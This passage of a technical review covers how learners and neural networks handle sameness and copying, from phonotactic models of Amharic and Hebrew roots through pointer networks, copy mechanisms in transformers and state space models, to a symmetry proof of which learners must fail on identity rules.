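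The program's code lists the pairs that the new ban covers, such as *bb*, *mm* and *kk*, for every consonant in the sound inventory. All the pairs share one weight, so evidence from native roots counts against *th-th* too. For this reason, Tupper and Shahriari, who later proved that certain learners must fail at identity rules, group repairs of this kind with weight sharing. The list contains *th-th* only because the inventory contains *th*. Berent and colleagues suppose that speakers either have such sounds in their inventory while learning the language or add them when they hear them.

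The program with variables could represent the rule but did not always learn it. Under a different method of choosing bans, it learned a narrower ban on doubled continuants, sounds such as *s* and *th* in which the air keeps flowing. It therefore rejected initial *th-th* but not initial *ch-ch* or *j-j*. The program had narrowed its ban to fit four exceptional roots in the training data, all with repeated stops.

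### A placeholder for the copy

The other repair leaves the program unchanged and adds an identity marker, a special code for repeats, to the spelling of its data. Colavin, Levy and Rose (2010) used one for Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, in *Modeling OCP-Place in Amharic with the Maximum Entropy phonotactic learner*.

Amharic verb roots tend not to contain two consonants made at the same place in the mouth, so two different labials seldom occur together. Yet 36% of the roots in the study contain identical consonants, which share a place. Linguists usually explain this by saying that the root itself contains the consonant only once and a separate process copies it. Colavin and colleagues trained the Hayes and Wilson program on 4,243 verbs in two spellings, one with every consonant written in full and one with each copy replaced by X, a placeholder that has none of the ordinary features.

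The verb *zərətt'ət'ə*, "to trip up by entangling the feet", shows the difference. Its consonants are z-r-t'-t', where *t'* is a *t* with a sharp release made by closing the throat. Suppose the grammar bans one coronal stop (a stop made with the tip of the tongue, such as *t*, *t'* or *d*) directly after another and gives this ban a weight of 2.

| Root | Spelling | Times it breaks the ban | exp(−score) |
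|---|---|---|---|
| z-r-t'-t' (real verb) | in full | 1 | 0.14 |
| z-r-t'-t' (real verb) | z-r-t'-X | 0 | 1 |
| z-r-t'-d (invented) | the same in both | 1 | 0.14 |

In the full spelling, the ban penalises a real verb as much as the kind of root it should exclude. Sparing the verb requires separate bans for each consonant at each position in the root, such as "*t'* followed by a coronal stop other than *t'*". The consonant *b* alone needs six such bans, whereas with the placeholder, three bans cover all the labials. Colavin and colleagues wrote these grammars by hand and needed 384 bans for the full spelling but 27 for the placeholder spelling. The placeholder, X, also keeps the fourth position in the root, so z-r-t'-X stays distinct from z-r-t', "to insult".

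They compared the grammars with 20 Amharic speakers' ratings of invented verbs on a scale from 1 to 6. For each spelling, they tested both the hand-written bans and bans the program selected, and tracked how well the grammar fit the ratings as the program added more bans.

| Spelling | Source of the bans | Best correlation with ratings | Number of bans at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | By hand | 0.45 | 384 |
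| In full | Program | 0.34 | 80 |
| Placeholder | By hand, plus 13 from the program | 0.45 | 40 |
| Placeholder | Program | 0.37 | 380 |

With the placeholder, the hand-written grammar fit equally well using about a tenth as many bans. The program's own grammar improved only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.37, and Colavin and colleagues report no test of that rise. They stress that the program's grammar did significantly worse than the hand-written one in the full spelling but not in the placeholder spelling. However, the gap may remain even though it is no longer significant.

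The placeholder did fix a more specific error. Stops in an Amharic root have a weak tendency to agree in voicing, which speakers ignore when they rate invented verbs. In the full spelling, every repeated stop counts as another pair that agrees, so the program overestimated the strength of this tendency and gave lower scores to verbs that speakers found acceptable. The placeholder removes those pairs, and the program no longer made this overestimate. Colavin's later dissertation, *Phonotactic probability in Amharic*, found that identical consonants are more common than expected in some positions, but that speakers show no preference for them. This is consistent with leaving copies out of the count.

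The Amharic study does not show that a marker helps with unseen symbols, since the invented verbs used only the 14 most frequent and evenly distributed consonants. A marker could still help in Hebrew, where it would turn the root b-b-g into b-X-g, th-th-k into th-X-k, and k-th-th into k-th-X. Native roots almost never have X in second place and often have it in third. The program could therefore learn a ban on X in second place, in its original format and without variables. That ban would apply to *th* at once, because the marker gives the new root a feature it shares with the old ones.

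The marker would also reduce the excessive penalty for foreign sounds. The root k-th-X contains *th* only once, so it would break the ban on *th* once instead of twice.

### What someone has to decide first

Both repairs depend on a comparison that the program does not learn to make. With Wilson's variables, the test for sameness is built into the format, and the program learns from the data whether a rule about sameness is useful. With a placeholder, the researcher makes the comparison before training and has to decide which repeats are copies and which are coincidences.

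Colavin and colleagues say there are arguments for both spellings. The full spelling matches what people hear, and the one with X follows a standard linguistic analysis. A child learning Amharic hears the copied consonant and no X, so a theory of learning would still have to explain how the child recodes it as X. Marcus's complaint about the teacher in Seidenberg and Elman's model applies more strongly here, because the marker is present at test as well as in training.

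A marker can also discard information. The verb *bədəbbədə*, "to beat", has the consonants b-d-b-d, which the placeholder spelling turns into b-d-X-X. A root b-d-d-b would get the same spelling, so no grammar that works on these spellings could accept one and reject the other. Colavin and colleagues also used X for consonants that a root has historically lost. They write *gəbba*, "to enter", as g-b-X, which is also how a root g-b-b would be spelled. A marker that pointed to the position of the original consonant would avoid the first confusion, and a separate symbol for missing consonants would avoid the second, but someone would again have to choose these codes in advance.

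Leaving repeats out of the training data is a cruder version of the same decision. In *Phonological constraint induction in a connectionist network*, Alderete, Tupper and Frisch trained a small neural network on 3,489 Arabic roots, leaving out another 334 whose last two consonants are identical. The network learned the Arabic restrictions on consonants made at the same place. When they put the repeats back as ordinary three-consonant roots, the network misjudged the identical pairs, and extensive changes to its settings did not help.

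Alderete and colleagues compare the problem to "exclusive or", the classic example of a function that a network without hidden units cannot compute. The network has to reject *pb* and *bp* but accept *pp* and *bb*, so neither consonant is good or bad on its own. Their network had hidden units and could represent such a function, so the failure was again in what it learned. They add that in unpublished work, a recurrent network did learn the place restrictions from data that included the final repeats.

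In later work, models learn some of the structure that had previously been built in. Yang Wang's dissertation adds a component for reduplication, the copying of all or part of a word, to a maximum entropy learner. The learner infers the templates that determine the copy's shape, which are not directly visible in the data. The constraints that compare a copy with its base still come from linguistic theory.

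### Do people represent sameness?

If people have something like a variable or a marker, they should find rules about sameness easier than equally complex rules about arbitrary pairs. In *Learning the identity effect as an artificial language*, Gallagher (2013) tested this in two experiments with invented languages. Participants learned a distinction between identical and non-identical consonant pairs better than an arbitrary distinction. They also extended the identity distinction to pairs they had not met in training.

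The original Hayes and Wilson format gives no reason to expect the first result. Suppose one language treats *bb*, *dd* and *gg* as special, and another treats *bd*, *dg* and *gb* as special. If the format cannot refer to sameness, each language needs its own set of feature-based bans, and the first has no general advantage. If it can, one statement covers the first language, while the second still needs several. Gallagher compared the original program with Colavin and colleagues' modified version and concluded that people need an explicit representation of identity.

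Her experiments are good evidence that human learners favour sameness, but weaker evidence of the mechanism, because a different one could produce the same preference. Generalising to a new pair of consonants is also easier than generalising to a consonant with features the learner has never met. Linzen and Gallagher (2017) list several experiments, including Gallagher's, in which learners generalised to sounds absent from training, and some in which they did not.

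### Learning with some of the features hidden

Brandon Prickett's *Probabilistic Feature Attention as an Alternative to Variables in Phonotactic Learning* (2023) proposes such a mechanism in response to Gallagher and to Berent and colleagues. At each step of training, the learner attends to a random selection of features and ignores the others, so it cannot distinguish sounds that differ only in an ignored feature.

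A small example shows why this can favour repeats. Suppose a language has the words *bb*, *pp* and *dd*, and *t* never occurs. When the learner ignores voicing, *d* and *t* look the same, so *dd* counts as evidence for *tt*. When it ignores place, *p* and *t* look the same, so *pp* also counts as evidence for *tt*. The pair *td* gets support only from *dd*, *tp* only from *pp*, and *tb* from neither. Of all the pairs that begin with *t*, the repeat gains most, though nothing in the learner compares the two positions. The effect depends on *t* being a new combination of familiar features. *Explaining differences between phonotactic learning biases in the lab and typological trends* (Prickett, 2025) has since applied the mechanism to cases where what people learn easily in experiments differs from what is common in the world's languages.

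A similar idea works in neural networks. Prickett reported a failure in *Vanilla Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Nets cannot Model Reduplication* (2017). In these networks, an encoder reads the input one sound at a time, and then a decoder produces the output one sound at a time. In *Learning reduplication with a neural network that lacks explicit variables*, Prickett, Traylor and Pater (2022) got further by adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training.

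Their network had to turn a syllable such as *ba* into *baba*. It represented each sound as a list of features, each with a value of 1 or −1. They ran the simulation 25 times for each of the first two tests below and counted a run as a success only if every feature of the output had the right sign.

| Test item | Example | Successes without dropout | Successes with 75% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
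| New syllable, familiar sounds | *da*, after *di* and *ba* | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| New sound, familiar feature values | *d*, after *p*, *b* and *t* | 6 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| New feature value | *n*, after no nasal sounds | none | none |

Dropout helped with a new combination of familiar features, although the network still failed in 10 of 25 runs. Prickett and colleagues suggest that it helped because, when the units that distinguish *t* from *d* are off, the network is trained to copy a sound that could be either.

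The last row supports Marcus's claim, which he had backed only with simulations, that a network learns nothing useful about an input unit stuck at a value other than 0. The unit for nasal sounds was −1 throughout training and 1 in the test, and the network never copied the nasal correctly, with or without dropout.

Prickett and colleagues also simulated the infant experiments. They first trained the network to map random pairs of syllables to random third syllables, so that the training data contained all the relevant features but no identity rule. After they trained it on the infants' sentences, its average error in the first experiment was 0.49 on the familiar pattern and 0.52 on the unfamiliar one. In the second experiment, the errors were 0.67 and 0.68. Without the preliminary training, the network did not generalise.

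These differences are statistically significant but tiny, and Prickett and colleagues had used pilot runs to find out how many simulations they would need for significance. Matching the infant results is also weaker evidence now that Visser and colleagues have found no effect in hundreds of infants. The copying test is more informative because it requires the right answer, not just a slightly smaller error.

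### How new is a new sound?

Prickett and colleagues argue that their network generalises as far as people do. Whether it does depends on how the *th* in the Hebrew experiments is described. Berent and colleagues describe it with a feature for how wide an area the tongue tip constricts, and no native Hebrew consonant has the same value for that feature. On that description, Hebrew speakers generalised beyond the feature values they knew, which the network never did.

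Prickett and colleagues reply that standard theories of phonology do not use this feature. In a standard description, *th* combines three values that Hebrew speakers know from *t*, *sh* and *f*. That would put *th* in the second row of the table, with the new sounds that the network could often copy.

Berent and her co-workers had defended the unusual feature by pointing out that Hebrew speakers replace *th* with *t* when they borrow foreign words, but keep other foreign sounds. Prickett and colleagues answer that *th* is hard for speakers of many languages, and for English-speaking children too, so the replacement is not necessarily evidence about features. They also discuss experiments in which people extended repetition rules to signs from a sign language. They argue that the elements of those signs were not new either, because even people who do not sign have seen hands in many positions.

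Prickett and colleagues know of no experiment that conclusively tests people on a new feature value, and they doubt that one would be easy to design, because children soon stop reliably hearing most contrasts their language does not use. The Hebrew ratings therefore do not show whether speakers use a variable or generalise through familiar features. They do count against the original Hayes and Wilson program, which failed on *th* where the speakers succeeded.

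Other neural models of reduplication had appeared shortly before, including some by Colin Wilson. Gašper Beguš trained a network to generate speech sounds, without using hand-made features. When he set its internal variables to force reduplication, it produced forms such as *səsiju* from *siju*, although no reduplicated word in its training data contained an *s*. This tests whether the network can use a familiar sound in a new role, not whether it can handle a new feature value.

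Prickett and colleagues left out attention, a common component that lets the decoder look back at individual elements of the input, because they thought it might count as a built-in variable. In *Representations in neural network learning of phonology*, Nelson, Pater and Prickett (2020) likewise treat reduplication with attention separately from reduplication without variables.

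## Copying from the input as a built-in operation, 2014–2026

The attention mechanism that Prickett and colleagues left out of their network came from machine translation, where engineers were not concerned with whether it counted as a variable. Systems built to translate, summarise and hold a conversation kept failing on names, and one fix was to let the network copy words from its input.

A network that writes text usually chooses each word from a fixed list, its output vocabulary. It gives every word on the list a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A surname that is not on the list has no output unit, so its probability is zero even if it appears in the input. The network writes the placeholder UNK (for "unknown") instead. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017)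 shows a network's summary of a news article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. The summary begins "UNK UNK says his administration is confident".

A larger vocabulary does not help much. Because of training independence, the network learns little about a word that seldom occurs in training. In the same summary, it replaced the rare word *thwart* with *destabilize*, and so reported that the new government would destabilise the country's economy. When See and colleagues increased the vocabulary from 50,000 to 150,000 words, the summaries got slightly worse.

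### Attention

In the first encoder-decoder networks, the encoder squeezed the whole input into one vector of fixed length, and the decoder had to write everything from that. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 to give the decoder access to the encoder's activity at every position of the input. At each output step, the network does three things:

1. It gives each input position a score, calculated from the encoder's state at that position and the decoder's current state.
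2. It applies softmax to the scores, which yields positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
3. It multiplies the encoder's state at each position by that position's weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the decoder.

The usual formula for the score of position *i* is

score = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s + b),

where h_i is the encoder's state at that position, s is the decoder's state, and v, W_h, W_s and b are trainable. The network shares these weights across all positions, so it can find a relevant word in thirtieth place as it learned to do in third.

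Attention alone does not let the network write a name outside its fixed vocabulary. The network might put 0.79 of its attention weight on *Buhari*, but the result is a vector that still has to pass through the output weights, and none of those correspond to *Buhari*.

### Pointing at the input

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) removed the output vocabulary and used the attention weights as the output. If input position 4 has a weight of 0.79, the network outputs the item there with a probability of 0.79.

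The main task in "Pointer Networks" was to find the convex hull of a set of points, not to handle names. The hull consists of the points that a rubber band stretched around the set would touch. The answer is a list of input positions, such as 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 2. An ordinary network needs one output unit per position, so it has to learn the task again for each number of points. A pointer network has as many possible outputs as there are inputs.

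With 50 points, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps) found the exact hull in 1.9% of cases. Adding attention raised this to 38.9%, and a pointer network reached 72.6%. A pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points found the exact hull in 50.3% of cases with 100 points, but only 1.3% with 500. Its mistakes were mostly small, since even at 500 points its outlines covered 99.2% of the correct area.

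The points had random coordinates, so almost every test point was new. But the network received each point as two graded values, which already helps with new items, as in Negishi's model. The pointer network solved the problem of handling new points at the output, where no point needs its own trained weights.

### Copying or writing

A pure pointer network can only output items from its input, but most text needs both copied words and new ones. If someone says "my name is Chandralekha", a reply might be "Nice to meet you, Chandralekha", in which only the name comes from the input. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and presents a network called CopyNet.

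CopyNet scores every word in the vocabulary and every position in the input. All the scores go through a single softmax, so a higher probability of copying means a lower probability of generating a word from the vocabulary. If a word is available both ways, its probability is the sum of the two. After producing each word, CopyNet finds where that word occurs in the input and passes the encoder's state at that position to the decoder. This helps the network move to the next input word and so copy a long phrase in order.

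Gu and colleagues tested the network on made-up rules with variables. One rule might turn *a b c d* x *e f* into *c d* x *g*, where x stands for any string of 1 to 15 symbols. They used 200 rules with 200 examples each, half for training and half for testing. The table gives the percentage of test outputs that were entirely correct.

| What the rule does | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
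| Leaves x out | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Repeats x once | 3.3 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| Repeats x twice | 1.5 | 22.3 | 98.3 |
| Keeps x, drops y | 2.9 | 40.7 | 68.2 |
| Keeps both x and y | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.5 |

All three networks could learn a rule that requires no copying. The gap is widest where x appears twice, which is essentially how Indonesian forms plurals. However, the experiment tests only new strings of familiar symbols, because the symbols came from a vocabulary of 1,000 and each appears many times in the 20,000 training examples.

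In a second experiment, more relevant to the problem of names, the networks learned to answer simple remarks with a slot for a name, date or similar phrase. When the fillers for training and testing came from the same pool, CopyNet gave the expected answer in 61.2% of cases and a network with attention alone in 44.1%. When no test filler had occurred in training, the figures fell to 50.5% and 13.5%. Both networks worked character by character, so a new name could still consist of familiar characters.

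### The pointer-generator

The pointer-generator of See and colleagues is simpler and became better known. It reuses the ordinary attention weights for copying and adds one number, p_gen, which says how much to rely on the vocabulary at this step. The probability of writing the word *w* is

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on the positions that hold *w*).

A single logistic unit calculates p_gen from the decoder's state, its previous output word and attention's weighted sum. The unit adds 1,153 trainable parameters to a network of about 21.5 million.

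Suppose a network is summarising "Orrevik won the seat, and Orrevik thanked her voters", and the surname is not in its vocabulary. As it starts the summary, attention puts 0.5 on the first *Orrevik*, 0.3 on the second, 0.1 on *won* and the remaining 0.1 on other words. These figures are invented.

| Word | P_vocab | Attention | P(w) if p_gen = 0.2 | P(w) if p_gen = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrevik | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
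| won | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.055 |
| she | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

With p_gen at 0.2, the network's most probable output is *Orrevik*, a word for which it has no output unit. The training data doesn't need labels showing which words to copy. If a human summary in that data begins with an unknown surname, the network can reduce its error only by lowering p_gen and shifting attention towards that surname, and gradient descent does both.

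Unknown words usually enter such a network under one shared code. If another unknown surname replaced *Orrevik* throughout the input, every number in the table would stay the same and the new surname would get the 0.64. The copying half of the formula has no weights specific to particular words, so no word can have untrained weights there. The drawback is that the network can tell two unknown surnames apart only by the words around them.

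See and colleagues measured quality with ROUGE-1, which compares the words of a summary with those of a human summary on a scale from 0 to 100. On news articles, the network scored 31.33 with attention alone and 36.44 with copying added. It often repeated itself, so they added *coverage*, a running total of the attention each position has received, with a penalty for attending to the same position again. This raised the score to 39.53. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) reports that copying with coverage remained the best summarisation method until transformer models scored higher on ROUGE.

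### When copying takes over

Taking the first three sentences of each article as the summary scored 40.34, higher than any of these networks. News articles put the main points first, and ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that keep the original wording, so it favours systems that copy.

The pointer-generator copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. It seldom produced anything like the human-written headline "more questions than answers emerge in controversial s.c. police shooting". At its best, it produced sentences like "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1", where the word *beat* was not in the article.

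The average value of p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training but was only 0.17 at test. See and colleagues think this is because the network received the human summary word by word during training, whereas at test it had only its own previous words. Much of the remaining p_gen was concentrated where copied pieces joined, such as at the start of a sentence or at a full stop that cut one short. The network had learned how to copy and, to some extent, when, but the mechanism does not ensure that copying is appropriate.

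### Copying in transformers

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no recurrence and consists mainly of attention layers. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) tested whether small transformers copy well without help. They used twelve tasks in which the test items were longer than the training items or combined familiar parts in new ways. They also added a copying component that works much like the pointer-generator. It produces a second probability distribution, over the input symbols, and a weight for mixing it with the model's usual one.

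They also varied how the network represents order. An absolute code gives each position its own pattern, while a relative code represents how far apart two items are. In the last column, the relative code also links positions in the output to positions in the input. Each cell gives the share of fully correct outputs, first without the copying component and then with it.

| Task | Absolute | Relative | Relative, also from output to input |
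|---|---|---|---|
| Turn sentences into logical formulas (COGS) | 0.177 → 0.520 | 0.249 → 0.474 | 0.159 → 0.511 |
| Edit strings, new combinations of steps (PCFG) | 0.434 → 0.390 | 0.452 → 0.541 | 0.374 → 0.527 |
| Write a string of digits twice | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.444 → 0.460 | 0.017 → 0.283 |
| Reverse a string of digits | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.486 → 0.271 | 0.737 → 0.540 |
| Say whether two sets share a member | 0.500 → 0.501 | 0.500 → 0.413 | 0.504 → 0.528 |
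| Turn commands into actions, new uses of *jump* (SCAN) | 0.003 → 0.003 | 0.011 → 0.009 | 0.010 → 0.010 |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 0.137 → 0.164 | 0.233 → 0.238 | 0.346 → 0.403 |

Copying nearly tripled the score on COGS with absolute positions, and it improved the average score under every position encoding. But it did not help on several tasks, and it apparently hurt performance on reversal. Most of these results make sense given the assumptions built into a copying mechanism.

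Copying depends on attention finding the right position in the input. Writing a string twice requires only copying, but networks with absolute positions scored zero on it, with or without a built-in copy operation. They had trained on strings of up to 16 digits and were tested on strings of 17 to 24, so the test strings included positions whose codes had never occurred in training. The copy operation made digits easier to write, which didn't help because the digits were already familiar from training.

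Copying also requires the symbols of the input and output to match. In COGS, the word *rose* in the sentence reappears as *rose* in the formula. In SCAN, the command *walk* becomes the action I_WALK, which never occurs in a command, so there is nothing to copy. Ontañón and colleagues mention a variant by Akyürek and colleagues that adds a layer for translating words as it copies them. That would suit SCAN better, but someone has to supply the word pairs or the network has to learn them, and a new word does not yet have a translation. Gu and colleagues likewise say that CopyNet cannot be applied directly to translation.

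A network that works letter by letter can add *-ing* to a new verb, one of Marcus's examples, by copying the verb and then writing the ending. Copying does not help with replacing each 0 in a string with 1 and each 1 with 0, because copying the symbol at each position always gives the wrong one. A network can still learn that task through its ordinary output weights, with all their limitations.

The main limit of copying is that the answer has to be in the input, so a network cannot use it to state directly whether two things are the same. To say whether two sets share a member, a network must compare their elements and then write "true" or "false", neither of which it can copy. The networks scored around 0.5, about what guessing would achieve if both answers were equally common. In the toy language from the beginning, a copying network that has read Y can supply another Y. It can also rank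 YY above YZ, if someone compares the probabilities it gives to the two continuations. But copying does not help if the task is to answer "word" or "not a word". It also does not help with a rule such as "the third item must differ from the first two", because the right item may not have occurred yet.

The formula contains a test of sameness. To add up the attention on all positions that hold *Orrevik*, the program has to identify positions that hold the same word. It does this by ordinary word matching, which works for any word. But the pointer-generator uses the result only to add up probabilities and never gives its network a signal for "same" or "different".

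Copying components have since returned in work on symbols that never appeared in a transformer's training data. One example is *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026), where the embeddings cause further problems.

### Long strings and fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps a record of every position it has read, so its memory grows with the input and each new word takes more computation than the last. Several newer designs avoid this by returning to the fixed-size memory of older recurrent networks. The best known is Mamba, a state space model from 2023. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed that fixed-size memory makes such models worse than transformers at copying.

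Part of their argument is simple counting. A memory of 10 bits has 1,024 possible states, but there are 17,576 strings of three letters. Many strings must therefore leave the memory in the same state, and the model will give them the same output. It can copy at most 1,024 of them correctly, or about 6%. In general, with *S* possible states and an alphabet of *D* symbols, the error on random strings of length *L* is at least 1 − S/D^L, however much the model is trained.

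A transformer can copy a long string by lookup. Suppose it has just written *q*, *f*, *t*. It finds *q f t* in the original, copies the next letter, *m*, and then searches for *f t m*. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this. The method fails only if the same short sequence occurs twice in the original with different continuations, and longer search sequences make that unlikely. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that some five-letter sequence repeats is below 1%.

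Researchers trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters (trainable numbers) to copy random strings of letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. The accuracy of a Mamba model and an LSTM trained on strings of up to 50 letters fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A transformer with a suitable position code copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the strings, this transformer's accuracy held up for repeats of up to four letters and dropped from five onwards. This is good evidence that it had learned, without a separate copying component, to find its place in the string by looking up about five letters. Similar lookups arise in ordinary language models, and *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of their attention components do this kind of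 copying.

These experiments test length, since all the letters were familiar. They also show that the fixed-size models have trouble with storage. When the request came before the string, the models could ignore everything except the requested sequence, and they did as well as the best transformer. When the request came at the end, they would have needed to store the whole string.

The same weakness appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. A transformer with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a number in an invented phone book with at least 70 entries. Even the largest Mamba model never succeeded in copying 300 words of shuffled text. Unshuffled text was easier to copy, probably because a model can compress it.

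### How much is a matter of training

The counting argument sets a limit, but the limit is often high. Jelassi and colleagues themselves point out that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store about 2,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model with that much memory may still fail to use it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied this in models that use linear attention. This variant leaves out the softmax, so a model can add each new word to a fixed-size table instead of storing every word separately. They trained two models of about 340 million parameters on the same text, a linear model called DeltaNet and an ordinary transformer, and then gave them passages to repeat. At every step the models received the correct preceding words, which makes the task much easier than copying unaided.

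With passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the transformer predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could get about half right without having seen the passage, by guessing how the text would continue. So during ordinary training the transformer had learned to copy, but DeltaNet had learned very little about it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models specifically on copying. DeltaNet's accuracy rose to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, with no change in memory size. It now did better than the transformer on longer passages. DeltaNet's accuracy was 62% at 16,384 tokens, while the transformer, whose position code did not extend that far, dropped to 3% at 8,192. In separate single-layer tests, the amount a model could copy grew roughly in proportion to its memory, as expected from the counting argument.

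This changes how the earlier result should be interpreted. The fixed-size models could have copied passages of this length, but they lacked the inductive bias to learn copying from ordinary text. Only 1.7% of the tokens in a sample of such text completed a rare pair of words that had already occurred in the same passage, so the models had few examples to learn from. After the copying lessons, DeltaNet's accuracy on unseen text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. A milder treatment, which repeated some sentences in the training texts and gave more weight to words that depend on distant context, closed most of the gap in recall and made general prediction only slightly worse.

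### Hybrid models

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining fixed-size memory with attention, and many language models now do. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the combination should help. In their version of *selective copying*, the input is a long string with occasional numbers, and the latest number gives the distance back to the symbol to copy. A fixed-size memory can easily store the latest number but not all the symbols. Attention can retrieve the symbol, but if it covers only a limited stretch of the input, as in many models built for long texts, the number may be out of range.

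They proved that two layers can solve the task efficiently if a Mamba layer first carries the number forward and an attention layer then fetches the symbol. In experiments, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters learned it perfectly, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. With the layers in the opposite order, the hybrid was no better than a pure model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) has a related theorem about a task in which a model must track pointers as they change places and then fetch the item one of them indicates. A hybrid can do this, but a purely recurrent model cannot and, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, neither can a pure transformer.

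A few attention layers seem to be enough for a model to recall items from its input. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) describes a four-layer model in which one attention layer raised the number of items it could recall to 7 and two raised it to 10. Further attention layers made no difference. The model was tiny and its inputs had only 32 items, so the proportions may not carry over to large models.

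Trained hybrids do rely on attention to fetch information from the input. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling nine attention components in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, lowered its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on tests of stored knowledge, however, stayed at 70%.

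Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two memories more completely. They had two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a text, then deleted one memory before asking a question. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at retrieving an item from a list or small dictionary. With only the recurrent memory, they retrieved nothing, even from very short lists. The recurrent memory did preserve an instruction to answer in a certain language, which the models almost never followed when that memory was deleted.

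Deleting a memory puts a model in a state that does not occur in normal use, so some of the failures could be side effects of the deletion. To check this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention memory of one text with the recurrent memory of another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first text in the language requested in the second. The recurrent memory may also contribute to retrieval, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear-attention layers of hybrids help determine what the attention layers retrieve.

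One of the tests shows that a fixed-size memory can keep the parts of words but lose the information about which parts belonged together. The models read a list of words that included *sunflower* and *moonlight*, and then had to say whether *sunlight* had been on it. With the attention memory, they correctly said no. With only the fixed-size recurrent memory, they often said yes, although they rarely did so when just one half of the new word had occurred in the list.

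## A proof of which learners must fail, 2016–2024

Most of the failures described so far come from simulations, and a critic can respond that more layers or a different training method might have worked. Marcus said that such networks lack variables or cannot generalise outside their training space. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) objected that these terms have no formal definition, so nobody can establish whether a particular program has these limitations. They instead proposed a symmetry condition and proved that any learner that meets it must fail on certain identity rules.

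### The one-line proof

Tupper and Shahriari treat a learner as a function, L(D, w). D is the training data, a list of words with ratings, such as (CC, 1) for a good word and (GA, 0) for a bad one. L(D, w) is the score the learner gives the word w after training on D. The notation is the same whether or not the learner is a neural network.

A symmetry, σ, is a change to words that can be undone, such as reversing the order of the letters. Applying σ to the data changes the words and leaves their ratings alone. Two definitions follow:

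- The data are invariant under σ if σ(D) contains exactly the same rated words as D.
- The learner is invariant under σ if L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w) for all D and w. In other words, changing both the training data and the test word makes no difference to the score.

If both hold, the learner must give w and σ(w) the same score:

L(D, w) = L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, σ(w)).

The first step uses the invariance of the learner, and the second replaces σ(D) with D because they are the same.

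Such a tie is often reasonable. If a learner has no built-in preference for either position and all its training words are doubles like AA, there is no reason for it to score AB above BA. The theorem becomes interesting when people do see a reason to score tied words differently.

For the toy language of doubled letters, Tupper and Shahriari chose a symmetry that swaps Y and Z in the second position only.

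| Word | After the swap |
|---|---|
| AA | AA |
| AB | AB |
| EY | EZ |
| YY | YZ |
| ZZ | ZY |

If no training word has Y or Z in second position, the swap doesn't change the training data. A learner that is invariant under the swap must then give YY and YZ the same score, so it cannot have learned the rule. Adding more words like AA and AB would not help, nor would adding words like YA, in which Y comes first.

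Neural networks start from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different scores. Tupper and Shahriari therefore proved a second version of their result, which covers average scores. A single network may score YY higher than YZ by chance, but the two average scores over many runs must be equal.

### The experiment

They tested this on networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. The training data were the 24 words AA, BB and so on up to XX, rated 1, and 48 random words with two different letters from A to X, rated 0. They repeated each experiment 40 times and averaged the scores.

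With one-hot codes, AA scored close to 1, while YY and ZZ scored only about 0.3. Words with two different letters that included Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. Adding second and third hidden layers did not help, and YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY all had the same score to within statistical error. About one third of the training words were good, which is close to 0.3, so the networks may have scored these words by how common good words were in training.

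Tupper and Shahriari also gave each letter a random string of 26 bits, so that Y and Z shared active units with the training letters. YY and ZZ now scored above 0.5, but so did YZ and ZY. The overlap raised the new words' scores without helping the networks distinguish the doubles.

### Why gradient training is invariant

Applying the theorem to a network requires showing that its training is invariant. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, did this for a broad class of networks. Their argument starts from the fact that an ordinary network first multiplies its input by a table of weights. The rest of the network, however deep, receives only the results.

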